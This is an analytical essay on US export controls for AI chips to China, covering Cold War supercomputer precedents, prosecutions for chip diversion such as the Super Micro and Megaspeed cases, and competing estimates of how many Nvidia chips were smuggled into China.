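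This matters less for AI chips. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, so Washington needs the consent of very few governments. CoCom, by contrast, had to police machine-tool makers in half a dozen countries. Chipmaking machines are harder to control than chips, because Dutch and Japanese firms build many of the most important ones. The Netherlands agreed to restrict them only "under significant duress", a former American official told Lind and Mastanduno. Washington also announced its rules before its partners had theirs, and Chinese companies stockpiled machines in the meantime.

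### Supercomputers and the moving limit

Within the Cold War regime, the controls on supercomputers seem to have leaked very little. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, judged them effective "beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. They could count only the cases that came to light, but there are good reasons to believe that such cases were rare. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars each, and the few manufacturers built them in small numbers and sent their own engineers to install them.

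In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, began to control them jointly. They first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models, then in 1991 switched to a performance measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it from the hardware alone, including the speed of each processing element and the length of the numbers it handled. MTOPS is thus a forerunner of TPP, and neither measure depends on who the buyer is.

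In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which took in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, they needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell to military buyers in those countries from 2,000 MTOPS, and to civilian buyers above 7,000. Tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

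| Date | Limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers |

Under the double limit, exporters had to decide which customers were civilians. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by congressional auditors, found that exporters often lacked the information to do this, particularly in China. Companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences in less than two years. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

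Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and officials to check every such machine after delivery. The checks could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used, and China did not allow them until June 1998. In August 2000 the government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in tier 3 and set a single, much higher limit for all of them.

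Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every thirteen months. Ordinary technical progress explains much of this rise, but some increases outpaced it. The Bush administration justified the 2002 limit partly by predicting that servers with 32 processors would soon be widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO surveyed ten companies and found one that sold such a system with the processor in question. GAO noted in 2006 that the government had replaced MTOPS with a different unit. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* makes the same complaint about today's chip limits, arguing that a fixed number falls behind the market and officials have to keep changing it.

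### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues defined the lower bound of controllability as the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot, in practice, keep from a determined buyer. They treated controllability as a matter of degree. Where controls work, the buyer pays more, waits longer, goes without the maker's support and runs a high risk of detection. Those burdens shrink as a product becomes common. A limit set below the bound costs exporters money while denying the rival very little. This is close to Rasser's standard.

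A workable limit also needs an upper bound, set by the computing power that the most worrying military uses require. A limit protects nothing if ordinary computers can already handle those uses. The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,500 by 1997. An important group of military uses began at about 7,000, so the range for a workable limit was narrow and shrinking.

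The authors estimated the lower bound from six features of a product. The table applies them to AI chips.

| Feature | Hard to control in 1995 if | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | it needs no special room or cooling | A chip fits in a shoebox; the newest rack-sized systems need liquid cooling |
| Units in use | there are more than 200 to several thousand | Millions |
| Sales channel | dealers and resellers handle it | Server makers and distributors handle many sales |
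| Entry price | it costs under about $500,000, or roughly $1 million today | About $25,000 for an H100, $550,000 for a server with eight B300s |
| Upgrading | the owner can add processors without the maker | The owner can connect more servers |
| Age | two years have passed since the first shipments | The H100 passed this point in late 2024; the B200 is reaching it now |

Individual chips fail almost every criterion. The two-year rule alone would put the lower bound at the H100's TPP of about 15,800, far above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. Even Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, exceeds 4,800, with a TPP of about 5,300. In comments to BIS, CNAS (2024) called telling such cards apart from data-centre chips "to some extent intractable". The ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review fits the rule better, but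 only until the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, also counts as uncontrollable.

Clusters further weaken any limit on single machines. In 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, engineers had linked ordinary computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective. That was only partly true at the time, because cheap networks were slow and many military problems ran badly on them. AI developers now build all their largest systems as clusters, with fast networks made for the purpose. Developers who can't get the best chips can link more of the weaker ones, though this takes more hardware and electricity. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s.

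A large cluster is far easier to control than the individual chips in it. Ten thousand chips need a building, a power supply and a seller with a large stock, much as a supercomputer did in 1985. By the Stanford test, a government has a poor chance of keeping a few dozen H100s from a Chinese laboratory but a much better chance of preventing a secret purchase of 50,000.

The two-year rule was the weakest part of the method. GAO objected in 1998 that the study offered no evidence for its claim that computers below its bound were uncontrollable. It also objected that the study called the cost of tracking them intolerable without estimating it. GAO asked agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, and they could not provide any.

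Chip prices since 2025 support GAO's side of the argument. Under the rule, a B300 server should have been easiest to control when it was new, but its markup in China rose from small in late 2025 to very large a year later, when the model was older and more common. Even allowing for worldwide demand, a product does not become less controllable simply by getting older, and much depends on how hard governments and sellers try to control it.

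## What prosecutions and investigations show about how chips get through

Court records are the best evidence of how hard sellers and governments try to stop AI chips from reaching China, because prosecutors have to describe who bought the machines, who lied to whom and which inspections took place. Much of what they describe is still allegation, because the claims in an indictment are unproven until a jury has heard the evidence. A guilty plea settles the case only against the person who entered it.

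### Where each seller's duty to check ends

Many companies are involved in making and selling an AI server. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes the dies, and other manufacturers assemble them into modules. Nvidia sells these largely to server builders such as Super Micro Computer of California, which install them in finished machines. A server builder may sell directly to a data centre, or to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which finds the customer. Freight forwarders arrange the shipping, and banks process the payments.

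Each company is responsible for its own transaction. It must work out whether the item needs a licence and refuse the sale if it knows the item is going somewhere it isn't allowed to go. The export regulations let it take the customer's word unless there is a red flag, or sign that something is wrong. The seller must then investigate and may not protect itself by avoiding bad news. After the sale, it usually has no duty to track the item unless a licence imposes one. Nvidia therefore checks the server builder, the server builder checks the distributor, and the company that knows most about the chips is furthest from their final user.

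Officials did not have to approve sales in much of this chain. A sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export, so it normally needs no licence. Until November 2026, a seller could also ship these chips without a licence to most companies in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. A smuggler who could pass for one of these buyers therefore had to deceive only the seller.

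How the government can punish a company depends on what the company knew. A company that exports a controlled chip without a licence can owe a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. A company whose customer did the exporting is generally liable only if it had "knowledge". The regulations define that word broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer if a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

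Civil cases by BIS and criminal cases by the Justice Department often run side by side, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. In July 2025 a leading American supplier of chip-design software resolved both kinds of case at once, over exports to a Chinese entity on the Entity List. It paid a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeited $45 million.

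The criminal standard affects who ends up in court. A broker who forges an end-user statement plainly knows something is illegal, while a large seller that accepted the statement too readily may only have been careless. Most defendants in the chip cases are brokers and owners of small firms, and the large manufacturers appear as the companies they deceived.

### The Super Micro case

The largest of these cases by value involves people inside a manufacturer, Super Micro. Prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. They allegedly had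 a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, then sent the machines on to China. The indictment covers Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

The Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' specific figure for servers diverted to China is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of what went there. The $510 million works out to about $170 million a week, seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years. The defendants may have been hurrying to beat a broader licensing rule covering Southeast Asia, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 before BIS withdrew it.

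Super Micro's own compliance check was the first to fail. Its compliance team had to approve the orders, and prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives gave the team false records. When Super Micro audited Company-1's storage sites in August 2025, the defendants allegedly put out thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers. Prosecutors allege that some of the replicas were later reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, which gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first led them to Company-1.

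Even an honest audit in August would have come three months too late to stop the $510 million in servers, though it could have prevented later shipments. The allegations also show that an inspector learns little by counting machines without switching them on.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company said in August that nobody now in its senior leadership had known of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that servers were diverted, but a jury has yet to decide whether Liaw took part.

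On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of using several companies as fronts for buyers in China. Some of the final customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The Justice Department told reporters that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If prosecutors can prove this, some of the servers went to the kind of buyer that a high black-market price hardly deters.

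Shao and Chang are fugitives, so only Sun and Liaw, whom agents arrested in the United States, have had to answer in court.

### Small firms with large orders

Most of the other American cases involve small companies that allegedly bought chips under false pretences. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, the best known of them, in December 2025. Morrison Foerster describes a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, mainly Nvidia's H100 and H200. Some of those chips probably never left the United States. Buyers posed as American customers or as agents for customers in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then disguised the goods and gave customs a false description.

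One defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, before the operation became public. He had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The claims against two others, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, were still allegations in early 2026. The sellers' checks on their customers failed, and so did the initial customs controls, which rely on the exporter's description of the goods.

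On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on locating chips, reports that the servers contained A100s, H100s and high-end gaming cards. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, none of which has gone to trial.

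Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. That is a plausible price for an ordinary eight-chip H100 server, so it would not have alerted the supplier. The Malaysian payments were much stranger, since shipping companies do not normally buy servers by the hundred, but Earthmade's bank was better placed to notice them than its suppliers were. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for this mismatch between the company that pays and the company that is supposed to use the goods.

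Two smaller cases show how visible the warning signs could be. The owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly sent chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They founded the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips, and a supplier could have found the founding date in a public register. The company later failed a BIS check in Singapore on who was using its goods. In Florida, four people allegedly ordered chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

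| Case | Sum named by prosecutors | Period of alleged conduct | Charges made public | Time from start to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 months |
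| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports | From 2023 | December 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in purchases, at least $510 million of it diverted within weeks | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | About 2 years |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | About 3 years |

In each case, about two years or more passed between the start of the alleged scheme and the first public charges. Investigators usually know about a scheme for some time before they charge anyone, so these figures overstate how long it stayed hidden, but the chips were in use in China in the meantime. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the ALX and Earthmade cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

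### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia knew well as a customer, runs data centres, so it has an obvious reason to buy AI servers. The inquiry concerns whether the chips it bought stayed in those data centres.

*US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into possible export control violations by Megaspeed. The authorities also said that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. These may have been late deliveries of earlier orders, or Megaspeed may have bought them from server builders and resellers. If it bought them from other sellers, Nvidia's refusal had little effect,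 because Nvidia could refuse only its own sales.

In the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege more specifically that Shao bought servers on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China while concealing the real buyers. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export control law seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

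Such a count matters because import records show only how many chips arrived. Subtracting the chips still in the data centres would give the number missing, if any, but nobody has published a reliable count. Missing chips would not by themselves prove smuggling to China, since a company can lawfully resell chips or keep some in storage, but Megaspeed would then have to document where they went. Whoever does the count also has to check that the machines work, given what prosecutors allege happened at Company-1's warehouses.

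Malaysia and Singapore have also stepped up their investigations, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed over suspected false declarations linked to server purchases, according to Ng (2026) in *What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling*. Singapore does not regard itself as bound to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier about the final user can break its own law. This lets the authorities pursue people whom American courts cannot reach, provided that the buyer made a false statement in Singapore.

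### Huawei's dies at TSMC

Huawei allegedly evaded the controls at the manufacturing stage, before the chips were built into servers. It allegedly used front companies to order dies that the US government had barred TSMC from making for Huawei.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The physical evidence that a TSMC die ended up in a Huawei product is strong, but the account of how it got there rests on official findings and testimony to Congress, not on a criminal trial.

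TSMC's customer check failed even though a chip foundry, unlike a server distributor, receives the chip's design. BIS built on this advantage in January 2025 with a rule under which a foundry can no longer rely only on the customer's word about who will use an advanced logic chip. The foundry must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is approved or a trusted company vouches for the chip's technical properties.

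### Nvidia's account

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the company's side to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that Nvidia has a global team that examines potential sales for red flags. The company has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang also mentioned Nvidia's new tracking software, but said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

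Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants were rushing servers to China that same month. At the December hearing, Huang testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

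Huang said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would divert them. If true, this is a good defense to a criminal charge, since a seller who believes its customer is honest does not willfully help a smuggler. It is a weaker defense to a civil charge because, under the regulations, a seller can have "knowledge" if it disregarded strong warning signs, even if it never formed a belief. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

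Jensen Huang said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling to Megaspeed, which it could have done out of caution or for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Knowing why would reveal a good deal about how Nvidia vets its customers. The two companies were also unusually close. Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and whom AFP describes as a suspected Chinese spy. He told the committee that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

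Senators of both parties were unconvinced. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accusing Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Those documents could show whether Nvidia's staff raised concerns about Megaspeed before June 2025 and what managers did about them.

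### Who catches smugglers

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS report on chip smuggling, reads the record as showing that outside scrutiny, rather than sellers' routine vetting, was decisive. Several cases fit this reading. An independent laboratory found TSMC's die in Huawei's processor, BIS inspectors checked on ALX's customers in Singapore, and Bloomberg's journalists traced Megaspeed's later imports. In the Super Micro case, a compliance team allegedly approved orders from a false customer for more than a year.

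There are exceptions. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed long before the American government confirmed an investigation, which counts in favour of the company's vetting if nobody outside prompted it. Grunewald also credits Nvidia staff with catching an attempt to send chips through Thailand. This seems to be the attempt described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, which alleges that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company.

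Court records are also a biased test of how well sellers vet buyers, because they rarely include the successes. When a seller turns away a suspicious buyer, there is usually no smuggling to prosecute. The cases therefore reveal little about what share of bad orders sellers stop.

But even when each seller vets buyers well, overall protection can be poor, because a smuggler who is refused can try another seller. Suppose that each seller independently turns away 90 percent of false customers. A smuggler who approaches five sellers then has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that will sell, and with ten sellers the chance is 65 percent. In practice, sellers' decisions are not fully independent, since a convincing front company will tend to convince all of them. Sharing the names of refused buyers would help against the clumsier front companies, but catching the better ones requires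 inspecting the machines in person, preferably with little or no notice.

The record is also skewed towards the United States. Nearly all these cases involve an American company, resident or supplier, because American agents can subpoena American banks, search American warehouses and arrest people in California. If a Taiwanese server builder sold to a Malaysian reseller who took payment from China through an Asian bank, the FBI could gather far less evidence. The American link in so many cases therefore reflects where investigators can look more than where most chips leak. The cases also overrepresent careless methods, because careless smugglers are easier to catch.

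Prosecutions also lag behind the smuggling. The charges brought in 2026 mostly concern servers that left in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the number of new indictments in a year does not show whether smuggling is rising or has stopped. Smugglers who started after prices in China jumped in 2026 may not be indicted before 2028.

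## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

Whether smuggling is "limited in scale", as Rasser wants, depends largely on schemes that investigators have not found. Three groups have tried to estimate the total. Epoch AI's estimate, from April 2026, is the most detailed. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and researchers use it to add up different chips. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about a third.

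Epoch AI made one estimate from the chips that leave legal channels outside China and another from the chips that resellers offer inside China. A smuggled chip normally has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly 90 percent of the total. The other ten cases range from a college student with six chips to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, with about 10,000. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

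Epoch AI then discounted the doubtful claims. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers went to China, as did between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed. It subtracted roughly another fifth for inaccurate reporting in general. Using the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Dividing 150,000 by Epoch AI's middle value of 25 percent gives about 600,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table repeats the simple calculation for other detection rates, assuming either that half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China or that none did.

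| Detection rate | Total if half the Megaspeed chips reached China | Total if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 435,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 135,000 |

The estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any other assumption. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated number of smuggled chips, because both ranges start at 10 percent.

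Chip smuggling is only loosely analogous to tax evasion, about 25 percent of which is detected. Tax authorities know who the taxpayers are and can audit a random sample to learn how much evasion they usually miss, but nobody can draw a random sample of chip smugglers.

Assuming a fixed detection rate of 25 percent also means that every chip investigators discover adds four to the estimated total. But a discovery could just as well mean that they have found a larger share of the same total. The Super Micro indictment, for example, might be a sign of many similar schemes, or it might have exposed the largest one.

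The 25 percent detection rate implies that undiscovered schemes delivered about 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the discounted Super Micro figure. That would require several more giant operations or a great many small ones. Giant operations are conspicuous, at least in hindsight. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the Super Micro servers went to a Bangkok company and would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred. The detection rate for the largest schemes may therefore be above 25 percent, though officials took about two years to bring charges even in the Super Micro case.

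The list of cases has become less certain since April. In late 2025, an Nvidia audit found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. But Grunewald notes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia's later statement is right, the last column of the table is the better one.

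The Information reported that, according to two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That is more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Nobody has established how much this figure overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, so adding it to the list could count some chips twice.

Public documents show far less smuggling than indictments do. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips over about six months, and it identified 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. At the prices Epoch AI uses to convert money into chips, those shipments held roughly 600 H100-equivalents, about a thousandth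 of Epoch's middle estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in the records, and smugglers have a strong reason to leave the names out. Its low count is therefore only weak evidence against the larger estimates, though it doesn't confirm them.

### From resellers to a total

The second estimate began with journalists questioning Chinese dealers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and was in direct contact with 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. CNAS assumed the true number could be from half to double what such searches found, and used a range of 38 to 150. It assumed each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

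Multiplying the middles of those ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips a year each, gives about 118,000 chips for 2024. CNAS's published median is about 140,000. The CNAS model also includes a second route, in which a cloud company in Southeast Asia buys chips for a real data centre and sends a large share on to China.

Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also raised the upper bound on sales per dealer for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips and scaled up its estimate to include buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate was 700,000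 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The weak point of this method is its assumption about sales per dealer. Seventy-five dealers selling 17 chips a month would move about 15,000 in a year, and at 1,000 a month they would move 900,000. The method also counts a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another, which seems likely because most sellers told reporters that they worked with several distributors. Some dealers may have no chips to sell, while the biggest may not need to advertise and so would not show up in a search.

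CNAS expected its estimates to understate the difficulties of large-scale smuggling because it had concentrated on how such smuggling could succeed. In October 2023, it gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Its later median estimate for the same year was more than ten times that number.

### Putting the two together

Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging them draw by draw, with more weight on the one based on known cases. The combined median is 660,000 chips, which is closer to the other estimate (700,000) than to the one based on known cases (530,000), even though the latter had more weight. This happens because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and averaging a typical draw from one with an extreme draw from the other pulls the median up.

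Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the range, giving a lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than that of either estimate alone. This would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but the estimates share five cases, and Epoch AI concedes that some servers the Financial Times saw on sale may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but its estimate from known cases does not support that much confidence. If that estimate follows a skewed (lognormal) distribution, as is usual for such models, there is about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000, so the bottom of the published range is less certain than it looks.

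### Three estimates with the same roots

*ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table compares *ChinaTalk*'s median for 2025 and CNAS's median for 2024 with Epoch AI's.

| Year and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
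| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The three estimates are close, given how little anybody knows, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and uses a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI built its dealer estimate on CNAS's ranges. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's tally of known cases is the most independent part, but it also includes several deals those newspapers reported.

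The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips because they rest on different assumptions about which models smugglers carried. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67 percent, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk counted all of CNAS's 140,000 chips as H100s. If it had used CNAS's mix of models, ChinaTalk's total would have been about 415,000.

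The Super Micro case shows how easily these models' estimates change. Before prosecutors announced it, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 smuggled chips for 2025. Afterwards, the author raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 percent.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on dealers or on a detection rate. When one country sells to another, both record the trade, and a large mismatch can be a sign of false declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April study.

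Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese records because the trade is legal in China and importers have little reason to lie to customs there. A false declaration is useful in Malaysia, which in 2025 began requiring permits to ship AI chips of American origin.

Two seizures fit this pattern. In June 2026 Malaysian officers found 72 servers, worth about $13 million, awaiting re-export as "computer parts" in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). A second shipment, worth $12.2 million, was travelling from one Asian country to another labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Neither shipment would have counted as a server export in Malaysia's statistics.

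Trade statistics can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where it is going next. If a factory in Malaysia assembles an ordinary server and a trader in Singapore resells it to China, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in the export figures, and the two customs services may file the same machine under different codes. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent for expensive electronics, which cannot explain a sixfold gap.

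The customs codes are also too broad. Tom's Hardware, writing about a jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, acknowledged that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. The average price per machine would help distinguish them, since an AI server costs several hundred thousand dollars. It would also help to know whether a similar gap existed before the October 2022 export controls, when nobody needed to smuggle these chips.

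CNAS found it suspicious that Singapore provided 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's AI companies seemed to need. Nvidia's annual report attributes this to customers who have their invoices sent to Singapore and the goods sent elsewhere. Some of those goods could still have been smuggled to China, but the 18 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how many chips went there.

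If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 140,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate, or a fifth of Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000. The trade data cover only one route and miss anything that smugglers hid from Chinese customs as well, so they are compatible with a total of 660,000 or with half that.

### Small for the world, large for China

According to Epoch AI, the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and about as much as the American AI company xAI had. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million more H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up 19, 35 or 57 percent of China's total under the low, middle and high estimates of smuggling.

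ChinaTalk's accounts look very different at first sight, with smuggled chips at only 16 percent.

| Source of China's computing power, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) |
|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips abroad, used by remote access | 1,026,000 |
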